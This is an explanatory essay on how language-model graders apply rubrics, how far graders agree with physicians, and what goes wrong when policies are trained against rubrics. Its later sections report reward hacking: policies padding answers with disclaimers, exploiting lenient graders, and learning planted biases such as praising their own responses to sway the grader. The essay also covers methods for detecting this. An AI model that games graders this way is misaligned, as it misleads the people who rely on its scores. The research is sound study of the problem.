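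One remedy is to tell the grader that other answers may be acceptable. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, graders receive the full reference solution and are told to credit departures from it only if they are legally sound. This works only if the grader can recognise a sound alternative, so the grader still needs some of the legal knowledge that the reference was supposed to make unnecessary.

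For writing, tone and personal advice, there may be no correct answer to put in the criterion. If someone asks for help with a letter to a grieving friend, the reference answer might mention a shared holiday. A criterion that required this would penalise a letter that offered to cook dinner instead. The criterion's author could require "a specific memory or a specific offer of help", which allows both. But this wording still reflects the author's view of what a good letter contains, and a short, plain letter might comfort the friend more.

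### What a grader gets wrong on its own

Reference-free criteria avoid these problems by leaving more to the grader, so gaps in the grader's knowledge can cause errors. A grader that treats the full 780 mEq as safe will mark "the dosage advice is accurate" as met for the most dangerous response. This mistake would be as systematic as a wrong reference and harder to find, because a doctor reviewing the rubric could correct "recommends 780 mEq" but would see nothing wrong with "the dosage advice is accurate."

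Graders without a reference also tend to be generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 models that gave overall ratings to single responses. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale and varied when the same model graded the same response again. The study suggests that most responses look good when a grader sees them alone. A specific criterion gives the grader more guidance than a request for an overall rating, but a criterion such as "the explanation is clear" could easily lead to the same leniency.

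Krumdick and colleagues found that graders were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. This bias was especially large when the graders had no reference answer or used their own as the reference, and smaller when they had a human-written reference.

Checking a grader against a small number of expert labels helps only to a limited extent. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that when a grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting its biases statistically can at most halve the number of reliable labels required. The result concerns measuring a model's performance, not training it, but it suggests that a few labels can't replace knowledge the grader lacks.

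On matters of taste, the difficulty is that users' preferences differ, not that the grader lacks knowledge. If a criterion asks for a "warm tone", a grader biased toward exclamation marks and frequent praise will reward them for every user, including those who find them insincere. A reference answer would only replace the grader's bias with the preferences of the person who wrote it.

### Choosing a form for each criterion

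A criterion about a fact, a calculation or a required step should usually contain the answer, provided that someone has checked it. If the answer is a number, a date or a short piece of text, a language model can find the response's answer and a program can then compare it with the one in the criterion. If several answers are acceptable, the criterion can give a range or list them. If there are too many to list, it may be better to show the grader a source and let it judge, though it may then give credit for something the response doesn't contain.

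Some reference-free criteria require little outside knowledge because the prompt supplies the standard. A grader can tell whether a response is in Spanish or uses the patient's weight correctly by comparing it with the request. Clarity, tone and the quality of an argument are harder to grade. A rubric author can make such criteria more concrete, for example by replacing "clear" with "explains each medical term when it first appears". The new criterion is easier to grade, but it can reward a response that explains every term and is still confusing.

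Most rubrics mix reference-based and reference-free criteria because most useful responses have to be both correct and well made. A rubric with only reference-based criteria could give full marks to a disorganised list of correct facts. If all the criteria were reference-free, the grader would have to determine the correct dose itself.

The balance between the forms can also change during training, even if the rubric's weights stay fixed. Suppose that a rubric gives 20 points for correct facts and 2 for a reassuring tone. Early on, responses differ mainly in their facts. Once the policy gets the facts right every time, those 20 points no longer distinguish responses, and the grader's opinion of the tone determines the whole update.

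## How much do graders still disagree once the criteria are fixed?

In two studies, physicians who applied the same criteria to the same medical answers disagreed on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the verdicts. Language-model graders agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other. This is only partly reassuring, because when experts split over what a criterion means, nearly all the models may apply the same interpretation.

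Graders who accept the same criteria can still disagree about whether a response meets one of them. This is a separate problem from disagreement over which criteria belong in the rubric.

### What the wording leaves open

A verdict can be doubtful for several reasons. These invented examples return to the patient on lisinopril who asks about ibuprofen, and to the dose of sodium bicarbonate:

| Source of doubt | Criterion | Response | Reason to mark it met | Reason to mark it not met |
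|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague word | Uses plain language | Is easy to follow except for the term "renal function" | One term doesn't spoil the explanation | The patient may not know the term |
| Threshold | Recommends about 150 mEq | Recommends 130 mEq | The dose is within 15% of the target | A dose should be closer than that |
| Implied content | Says that ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect | Says to check blood pressure more often while taking ibuprofen | The advice makes sense only if ibuprofen affects blood pressure | The response never states the effect |
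| Partly met | Advises asking a pharmacist and checking kidney function | Advises asking a pharmacist | The patient will get expert advice | Half of the criterion is missing |

General instructions to the grader can settle some of these doubts. Zhang and colleagues, who compared yes-or-no verdicts with ratings, told their graders that a criterion with several requirements is unmet if any of them is missing, but that a response doesn't need to include every example listed after "such as" or "including". A response that mentions only cramps therefore meets a criterion about "unpleasant gastrointestinal side effects such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", but it would fail a criterion that required all three.

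Whether implied content meets a criterion is harder to settle with a general rule. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had two groups of physicians in China grade the same responses to medical cases, using 30 yes-or-no criteria per case. One case described a patient with long-standing diabetes, high blood pressure, chest tightness and near-fainting. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a plausible overview that identified the main warning signs, but the two groups disagreed on most of the criteria. Many of the disputed criteria required explicit guidance, such as when to seek emergency care or a warning not to adjust medication without advice, and the response covered several of these only in general terms. The groups agreed on nearly all the criteria for Grok 4.1 Fast's response to the same case. Disagreement therefore depends on the response as well as on the wording of the criterion.

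### Mistakes and differences of reading

Some disagreements come from mistakes. If one grader overlooks a warning in the last paragraph, pointing it out resolves the disagreement. But if both graders have read the warning and one thinks it is too vague to meet the criterion, neither has made an obvious error. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one verdict is reasonable.

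A developer can often tell these cases apart by showing each grader the passage the other relied on and asking for a new verdict. If a grader changes their verdict, they probably overlooked something the first time. If both keep their verdicts, they probably understand the criterion differently. The test works less well when a junior physician knows the other verdict came from a senior one.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found a clear case of differing interpretations in law. Three examiners and 26 language models graded 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination. All were given the question, a reference answer and the official grading regulation, which combines the correctness of the conclusion with the quality of the reasoning. They gave each essay one score out of 10 rather than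 judging each criterion separately.

The examiners agreed well on two of the three questions. On the third, about when a director's actions bind a company, some candidates reached the right conclusion without naming the section of the law that protects people who deal with the company in good faith. The regulation does not specify how many points to deduct for this omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points, and the third examiner gave them 1 or 2. One could defend the higher scores because the conclusion was right and much of the reasoning was sound, or defend the lower ones by arguing that a lawyer who doesn't know the decisive rule reached the right result by luck.

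On these answers, 22 of the 26 models gave scores in or near the range of the two more generous examiners, and three gave scores between that range and the stricter examiner's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the stricter examiner, with an average of 2.33, and it did not consistently stay within that examiner's range. Only three answers had the disputed omission, and only one examiner took the strict view, so the study can't show how common that view is among Thai examiners. But it does show that many models can agree on a point that divides qualified people.

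### Three ways to count agreement

Raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which two graders agree, can be high simply because both mark almost everything as met. Suppose graders A and B each give 100 verdicts:

| | B: met | B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| A: met | 85 | 5 |
| A: not met | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. But each marks 90 criteria as met, so they would often agree even if they assigned their verdicts at random. Both would choose "met" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "not met" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

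kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If the graders had instead agreed on 45 "met" verdicts and 45 "not met" verdicts, with the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

The low kappa in the first case reflects a real weakness. Both graders found a fault in only five of the 15 verdicts where at least one did.

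Macro-F1 measures agreement separately for each kind of verdict and averages the results, so a rare kind counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for "met" is twice the number of shared "met" verdicts, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of disagreements, which gives 170 / (170 + 10) = 0.94. The same calculation for "not met" gives 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.50, so the average is 0.72.

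Macro-F1 looks higher than kappa because it doesn't subtract chance agreement. If both graders mark the same share of criteria as met, one measure can be converted exactly into the other:

kappa = 2 × macro-F1 − 1

In that case, a macro-F1 of 0.5 means that the graders agree no more than chance would predict.

For more than two graders, or for numerical scores, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale. In the Thai study, the three examiners had an alpha of 0.36 over all 15 answers. Their alpha was 0.75 on ten of the answers but −0.34, worse than chance, on the five answers to the disputed question. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined three of the models more closely and found that they had an alpha of 0.77 over all 15 answers. The models agreed with each other more than the examiners did, mainly because they did not reproduce the examiners' dispute.

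### What studies of agreement found

Zheng and colleagues compared the physician groups on 82,500 verdicts, covering 11 models' responses to 250 cases. The average macro-F1 was 0.772. Because the groups marked similar shares of the criteria as met (51% and 54%), this score can be converted approximately to a kappa of about 0.54 and a raw agreement of about 77%.

In *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026), two doctors training as cancer specialists graded answers to real questions from people affected by pancreatic cancer. Their kappa on 424 criteria was 0.518 and their F1 score was 0.855. If the F1 score refers to "met" verdicts and the doctors gave that verdict about equally often, they agreed on about 80% of the criteria, and their macro-F1 would be about 0.76. The headline figures of 0.772 and 0.518 describe nearly the same level of agreement, although they look very different.

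Another medical study, *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026), compared GPT-5.4-mini with trained annotators on 3,864 criteria for responses by one model, GLM-5. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged whether short answers to 200 German medical questions were correct, without dividing the answers into criteria. The study also tested nine language models as graders.

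| Study | Graders compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Two groups of physicians | Macro-F1 0.77 |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.1 and physicians | Macro-F1 0.76 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, after training on physicians' verdicts, and physicians | Macro-F1 0.83 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two oncology fellows | Kappa 0.52 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5 and the fellows | Kappa 0.53 |
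| Du and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators | Raw agreement 95.4% |
| Philipp and colleagues | Pairs of physicians | Kappa 0.61 |
| Philipp and colleagues | One physician and the consensus of the others | Kappa 0.71 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash and the physicians' consensus | Kappa 0.69 |

The 95.4% agreement is still high after a correction for chance. GLM-5 met about 70% of its criteria. If the grader and the annotators each marked that share as met, chance agreement would be 58% and kappa about 0.89. But the task was probably easier, because the grader received the correct values from the patient's record and many criteria were about whether the response reported them accurately. Responses from one model also don't show how well the grader would handle another model's style.

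In the German study, Philipp and colleagues compared both Gemini 3 Flash and individual physicians with a consensus. The model's kappa was 0.69, slightly below the physicians' 0.71. Pairs of physicians had a kappa of 0.61, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the model's 0.69, because a consensus smooths out individual mistakes and unusual opinions.

The choice of physicians also affects the result. In *ClinConsensus*, most of the first group were residents, while the second group were more senior doctors. Agreement between the groups ranged from a macro-F1 of 0.706 on responses written by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 on those by DeepSeek V3.2. Zheng and colleagues attribute low agreement partly to responses that leave important points implicit. This fits the diabetes case, but the number of annotators may also explain some of the variation. The second group had 21 to 31 annotators per model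 for the four models with the highest agreement but 4 to 12 for the other seven, few enough that one unusually strict physician could have a large effect.

A language model can also disagree with physicians because it is consistently stricter. GPT-5.1, prompted to grade strictly, marked 37% of the criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51% and 54%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, agreed with the physicians slightly more than GPT-5.1 did, even before any special training (macro-F1 of 0.777). GPT-5.1's lower agreement therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a weaker understanding of medicine.

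Strictness can also change rankings, because it lowers scores most for responses that leave things implied. Zheng and colleagues ranked the 11 models by the share of criteria each met, with GPT-5.1 and the specially trained Qwen model as graders. The two graders agreed on the best model but on only two of the top three, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.79.

That trained grader agreed with each group of physicians more closely than the groups agreed with each other. It may have learned how strictly physicians usually judge, which would make it more predictable than any single physician. The test used responses from models absent from the training data, but the study does not report separating the medical cases in the same way. The grader may therefore have already seen physicians' verdicts on some of the same criteria, which would make the test easier than grading with an entirely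 new rubric.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used 631 German student essays in economics and medical education, which two to five people had graded on a total of 103 criteria. Replacing one person with the best-performing combination of model and prompt maintained or improved agreement on 91 of the criteria. This standard is relative, so it is easy to meet where the human graders disagree widely. The researchers tested 523 prompt configurations across 15 models, so the best result probably owes something to luck.

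### Grading the same response more or less strictly

All these comparisons need at least two graders. Zhang and colleagues instead tested how much one grader's verdict depends on its threshold for accepting evidence. They showed the grader the same response and criterion under three sets of instructions:

- **Conservative:** a requirement counts as met only if the grader can observe it directly in the response. Indirect or ambiguous support doesn't count.
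- **Neutral:** the usual instructions, with nothing added.
- **Permissive:** a requirement also counts if the response as a whole reasonably supports it, even without stating it word for word.

A yes-or-no verdict passes the test only if it is the same all three times. For the response that tells the patient to check blood pressure more often, a grader might mark "says that ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect" as not met under the conservative rule but met under the permissive one, which counts hints.

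Ratings from 0 to 10 were more stable than yes-or-no verdicts in seven of the eight combinations of policy, grader and subject. Judging all the criteria in one call made verdicts less stable in six of them. In seven combinations, verdicts were most stable when the grader gave the verdict before its reasons, rather than after them or without any.

Ratings have an advantage partly because of how the researchers measured stability. If the three instructions lead to ratings of 4, 5 and 6, the range is 2 points out of 10, so the stability score is 0.8. A yes-or-no grader with the same uncertainty might answer no, yes and yes, which would give a stability score of 0. Ratings make the reward less sensitive to small changes in strictness, but that isn't evidence that the grader understands the criterion more clearly.

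A verdict can also change at random, so Zhang and colleagues asked each grader for five verdicts under identical instructions and measured how often pairs of these verdicts agreed. If four of the five verdicts are "met", for example, six of the ten possible pairs agree. Ratings were again more consistent in seven of eight settings, and judging all the criteria together reduced consistency in seven. If a verdict often changes under identical instructions, the developer can't attribute a change in the three-way test to the strictness of the rule.

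A grader can be stable without being accurate. A grader that ignored the extra instructions would get a perfect stability score, and so would one that misunderstood the criterion the same way every time. The test is more useful for finding criteria whose verdicts depend on a choice nobody has written down.

### Writing the choice into the criterion

A rubric author can settle many doubtful cases in advance. The ibuprofen criterion could end with "advice to monitor blood pressure does not count on its own". Graders would then agree more often because the author has chosen the strict reading for them. A strict reading seems right for a safety warning, which a patient might miss if the response only hints at it, but it would be a poor choice for a letter of condolence, where a writer can show sympathy without stating it.

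Narrower criteria and more specific verdicts can also reduce disagreement. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on metabolic health in which precise yes-or-no criteria improved agreement between evaluators and made grading faster. In the paper's own rubrics for cancer care, a grader can mark a criterion as partly met only if the criterion explicitly allows it. For clinical decisions and use of evidence, the grader also records whether the response made an error or left something out. Two graders who agree that a response omitted the cancer's stage then don't need to decide whether that is as bad as stating the wrong stage.

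Careful editing does not remove all disagreement. Zhao and colleagues had two language models score sample responses with each draft rubric. If the scores differed by more than 20 points out of 100, another model revised the wording. An oncology fellow then reviewed the final criteria. The two fellows who tested the grading still reached a kappa of only 0.518. The study did not compare drafts with final versions, so agreement might have been lower without the editing. But comparing the models' scores could easily miss ambiguities that matter to people. Two models can read a criterion the same way even if physicians don't, and their total scores can be similar even when they reach opposite verdicts on individual criteria.

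### Taking a vote

If a criterion's wording is still open to interpretation, a developer can ask several people and use the majority verdict as the correct label. For most of their German questions, Philipp and colleagues had two physicians grade each answer and a third decide when the two disagreed. Voting works well against careless mistakes, because several competent people are unlikely to overlook the same sentence.

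Majority voting helps less when people understand the criterion differently. Suppose that 60% of qualified physicians would accept a hint about ibuprofen's effect and 40% would require a direct statement. A random panel of three would have a majority for "met" about 65% of the time, a panel of 11 about 75%, and a panel of 101 about 98%. The larger panel gives a much more stable label, but 40% of physicians would still disagree with it, and the vote doesn't show that they are wrong.

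A developer who chooses a grader for its agreement with majority labels can hide the minority view. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that this method would reject a model that graded like the stricter Thai examiner, because its scores would be further from the panel's average. Reports of high agreement between the chosen graders would then not show that a qualified examiner had disagreed.

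### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can award points in proportion to the share of graders who accept a criterion, instead of choosing one side's verdict. If three of five physicians mark the 5-point ibuprofen criterion as met, the response earns 3 points. A direct statement that satisfies all five, strict and lenient alike, earns the full 5, and a response that doesn't address the point earns 0. Training then favours the direct statement.

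Averaging graders' votes works well when one response can satisfy everyone, but on matters of taste that may be impossible. If half the graders want more reassurance and half find it condescending, a bland compromise that none of them would choose may get the highest average. The average also doesn't show why graders disagree, since a three-to-two split can come from a real difference of opinion or from two careless graders.

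People can't grade every response in a large training run, so the developer would have to use language models to reproduce the disagreement among human graders. The Thai results suggest that using many different models is not enough. Baumartz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which combining models was also insufficient, but pairing two with opposite biases improved the results. A developer could similarly instruct some graders to be strict and others to be lenient. The developer would still need a sample of expert verdicts to decide how many of each to use, since an evenly split panel would misrepresent a profession in which nine out of ten people are lenient.

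### Letting the grader abstain

A grader could also abstain and pass the case to a person. In the German study, physicians could abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and they did so more often on questions they considered difficult. The language models had the same option but rarely used it. Seven of the nine abstained in at most 0.51% of cases, and two of the strongest never abstained.

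A grader may be unsure because it lacks expertise or because the criterion is unclear. A cardiologist who knows lisinopril well may still not know whether a hint is enough to meet a criterion. The instructions would have to let the grader abstain for either reason, and abstentions would be more useful if the grader said which one applied. Since models seldom abstain on their own, a developer could regrade responses under conservative and permissive instructions and send an expert the cases in which the verdict changes.

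If the grader can abstain, the reward formula needs a rule for missing verdicts. Suppose the ibuprofen criterion is worth 5 points, advice to ask a pharmacist 3, and plain language 2. One response only hints at the interaction but meets the other two criteria. If the grader abstains on the hint and the formula leaves that criterion out, the response scores 5 out of 5. Another response states the interaction clearly and gives the advice, but in technical language, and scores 8 out of 10. Training would then favor the response with the vague warning. Leaving the criterion out for every response in the group would treat them equally, but the policy would learn nothing from that group about the most important point.

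## What goes wrong when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric?

A policy can learn to earn more reward from a rubric without writing better responses. One cause is grader error, where the grader marks a criterion as met although the response doesn't meet it as written. Another is a rubric gap, where no criterion covers something that matters, such as whether a patient could find the one important warning in a long response. A better grader makes fewer errors, but it can't close a rubric gap, which remains even when every verdict is right.

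Training makes both problems worse. A few mistaken verdicts in a test shift the average only slightly, but in training each update reinforces the responses that benefit from a mistake, so the grader makes that mistake more often. A grader's accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on responses from a policy that has trained against it.

### Separating grader errors from rubric gaps

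Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with a rubric from RubricHub, a large machine-written collection. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. All other settings were the same.

A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the results without influencing the training. The panel applied the same rubric to the same responses as the training grader, so any difference in their verdicts came from the graders. It also compared responses with the rubric and then without it, so any difference in its preference came from the rubric.

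On responses from the untrained policy, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both subjects. The weak grader mostly erred by accepting criteria it should have rejected. It did this for about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria, compared with about 5% for the strong grader.

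### How often new credit is undeserved

The policy answered the same 300 test prompts in each subject after every 25 training steps. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. They then calculated how much of this new credit the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ wₖNₖJₖ / Σ wₖNₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of a criterion, Nₖ is 1 if the training grader has newly accepted it, and Jₖ is 1 if all three panel models reject it. A criterion that only two of the three reject doesn't count as an error. For example, if the grader newly accepts criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the panel unanimously rejects only the one worth 3, the exploitation rate is 30%.

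| Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of medical training with the weak grader, almost two thirds of the new credit was for criteria that the panel judged the policy hadn't met. The panel's reward for this policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned more reward from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

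A rising rate can exaggerate the problem, because as a policy stops improving it earns less genuine new credit, and even a constant number of mistakes makes up a larger share. But the number of mistakes also grew during training, and a separate test, HealthBench, showed some damage. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. On this test, the errors wasted the later part of training but still left the weak grader's policy well above its starting score.

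It is less clear how many of the strong grader's disputed credits were mistakes. On other responses, which medical experts had also graded, the models on the panel had macro-F1 scores of 79.7 to 80.9 out of 100 against the experts, and the strong grader had 80.2. By this measure the strong grader was as good as the panel members, so some of its disputed credits may be defensible readings of criteria on which people would also disagree. The weak grader scored 76.3, only about four points lower, but its training run went much worse. Graders with similar accuracy on ordinary responses can therefore differ greatly in how easily a policy can exploit them.

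### What graders wrongly accept

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs into three kinds. The invented examples again use the patient on lisinopril:

| Grader's mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | Response that the grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Advises asking a pharmacist and checking kidney function | Advises only asking a pharmacist |
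| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | Says that ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect | Says only to check blood pressure more often |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | Says that ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect | Says that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same, and they stayed similar throughout training and in both subjects. This suggests that a better grader makes the same kinds of mistake less often. Language models sorted the mistakes by reading the graders' written explanations, which may not show how the graders reached their verdicts.

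In 32.9% of all cases, the grader accepted one part of a requirement and ignored another, although the instructions told every grader to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing. Splitting compound criteria would fix this more dependably than repeating the instruction. Clearer wording can also settle whether a hint is enough to meet a criterion, but it does less to prevent loose matching, because a grader can accept a related claim even when the criterion states exactly which claim is required.

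### Knowing when to stop

A developer who trains with a weak grader would like to stop before the policy gets worse. The training reward doesn't show when to stop, because it kept rising until the end or close to it in all four runs. A panel of expensive models would help, but it would have to give three more verdicts per criterion at every checkpoint.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no other model. They give the policy the rubric and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how likely the policy would be to write the same responses with the rubric in view and without it:

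gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy's ordinary responses become more like those it would write if it were given the rubric. Within each run, the gap and the panel's reward correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak grader and three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training reward peaked. The practical benefit was therefore small in these runs.

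This measure also can't detect a rubric gap, because its target is a response that follows the rubric. If the rubric has no criterion for length, the policy can approach the target while its responses keep getting longer.

The researchers found that the original policy could already write such responses. When shown the medical rubric, it scored 0.75 with the panel before any training, about twice the trained policy's highest score without the rubric. The policy's lower scores were therefore largely due to not knowing which points the rubric covered, and it may have learned to guess by including more points.

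### When the verdicts are right but the response is worse

For the medical policy trained with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from before and after training to 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original policy on 78.4%. They also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

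| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. A stronger grader reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by about one point with the strong grader and by more than two with the weak one. The smallest decline, in science with the strong grader, was 0.31 points.

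A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including things. The researchers used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria, which a response meets by including a fact, a warning or a feature of style, had 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which it meets by avoiding errors or unwanted content, had only 8.6%. The model could not classify the rest.

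During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The policy improved most on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. It improved by only 12.5 points on criteria that asked for specific statements, which made up almost half of the weight. A policy can add advice to see a doctor to almost any medical response, but it needs knowledge to state a specific fact.

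Under such a rubric, an extra sentence can easily earn points but rarely loses any. Suppose a response about ibuprofen adds a paragraph on every common painkiller. The addition might meet another criterion, and the rubric doesn't penalise the extra reading for the patient. Even a criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" gives limited protection, because after the first false claim, further ones don't lower the score any further.

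Rubric writers can't list every fault, because a response can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right. But they can give more weight to a few broad faults, such as irrelevant material and unsupported claims. The grader would then need more knowledge of its own, as with any reference-free criterion.

### How strong is the evidence for a rubric gap?

Even without a rubric, the panel had criteria to judge by. The researchers told it to rate five named qualities, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate response. These instructions amount to a general rubric that penalises exactly what the training rubrics left out. They seem reasonable for medical advice, but a panel with other instructions might have given completeness more weight.

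The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, so a longer response can score lower even if the same proportion of its claims are true. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01). The policy therefore seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. A patient may still be worse off with three errors among thirty claims than with one among ten, though the longer response also contains more useful information.

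No people compared the responses, and the panel's models may share preferences that patients or doctors don't have. The researchers trained only once for each combination of subject and grader, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. They acknowledge that their analysis of presence and absence criteria doesn't prove cause and effect. A better test would be to train two policies on the same prompts, giving absence criteria more weight in one, and check whether that policy's responses stayed shorter and more accurate.

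Their results on HealthBench questions don't test this, although HealthBench gives absence criteria 22.5% of the weight. The panel's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points there, but this was the same policy, trained on the same unbalanced rubrics, so the smaller decline must come from the different questions.

### Planting a bias in the grader

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which weakness the policy will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore created a weakness on purpose. Their system, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the normal rubric score:

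training reward = normal score + α × b

The value of b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the bonus. The features were particular words, phrases that offer a blessing, praise for the response itself, and a set format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for one feature at a time, using prompts from VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and from HealthBench. In the main experiments, α was 0.5, which is large given that the researchers counted any normal score above 0.5 as a success.

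They dated the start of reward hacking to the point where the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses. The table also gives an odds ratio for the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. A value above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

| Planted preference | VerInstruct: odds ratio | VerInstruct: start | HealthBench: odds ratio | HealthBench: start |
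|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Blessing phrases | – | No hacking seen | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Set format | 0.86 | Step 301 | – | No hacking seen |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 0.57 | Step 460 |

On both collections, the policy exploited features with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such features along with the good responses that contain them. The evidence covers only six runs, and the highest ratios are barely above 1, so it shows more clearly that features associated with poor responses take longer to spread. How often the original policy used each feature could also matter. The researchers suggest that rarity explains why two of the planted biases had no effect.

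Once hacking began, most of the features spread quickly, but the set format spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. When the researchers asked for each feature directly, the model supplied the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A larger bonus made the policy discover a bias sooner, but the format took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the size of the bonus.

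Self-praise was the last bias to appear but did the most damage. The policy trained on HealthBench without a planted bias improved from 42.8% to 47.4%, whereas the one that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1%. Because self-praise appeared late, a short trial could easily have missed it. A general test could have missed it too, because the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored slightly higher than the original on Arena-Hard, even though its instruction-following score had fallen from 31.7% to 23.7%.

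Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. The agent is given the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. By comparing early and late responses, its best version detected all six cases and placed the start an average of 20 steps from the reference point. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three. However, the planted biases are easier to detect than natural ones because each is a single feature with a fixed reward. The "normal" score also comes from a language model and may itself be biased.

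### Penalising a known trick

Self-praise also occurs without a planted bias. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, observed policies adding sentences like "The following advice is the most relevant", which can persuade a grader that the advice is relevant. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, saw policies write long evaluations of their own responses, which had a similar effect on graders, and added a fixed set of criteria that penalise such behaviour.

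A rubric can correct a known grader error by deducting points for self-praise. This can work even if the grader tends to be swayed by such praise, because noticing that a response praises itself is easier than judging whether the praise is deserved. For the ibuprofen question, a developer could deduct 3 points for "describes its own advice as accurate or complete". But someone has to notice each trick before writing a criterion against it, and the policy may then learn another.

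### Adding criteria during training

One way to catch new behaviour is to keep revising the rubric. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start with a rubric written by people and add criteria at every training step:

1. The current policy and an earlier version of it each write eight responses to the prompt.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the responses in pairs and looks for important differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
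3. It turns these differences into new criteria with weights, and a further step removes duplicates. About eight new criteria usually remain.
4. The grader scores the current responses with the old and new criteria together.

This method, OnlineRubrics, mainly addresses rubric gaps. In one example, the prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. A response that adds an irrelevant detail about solubility earns the same 9 points as a better response. After comparing the two, o3-mini could add a criterion about staying on the subject. Some of the criteria it wrote during training discouraged excessive detail and long lists, which the rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment rarely did.

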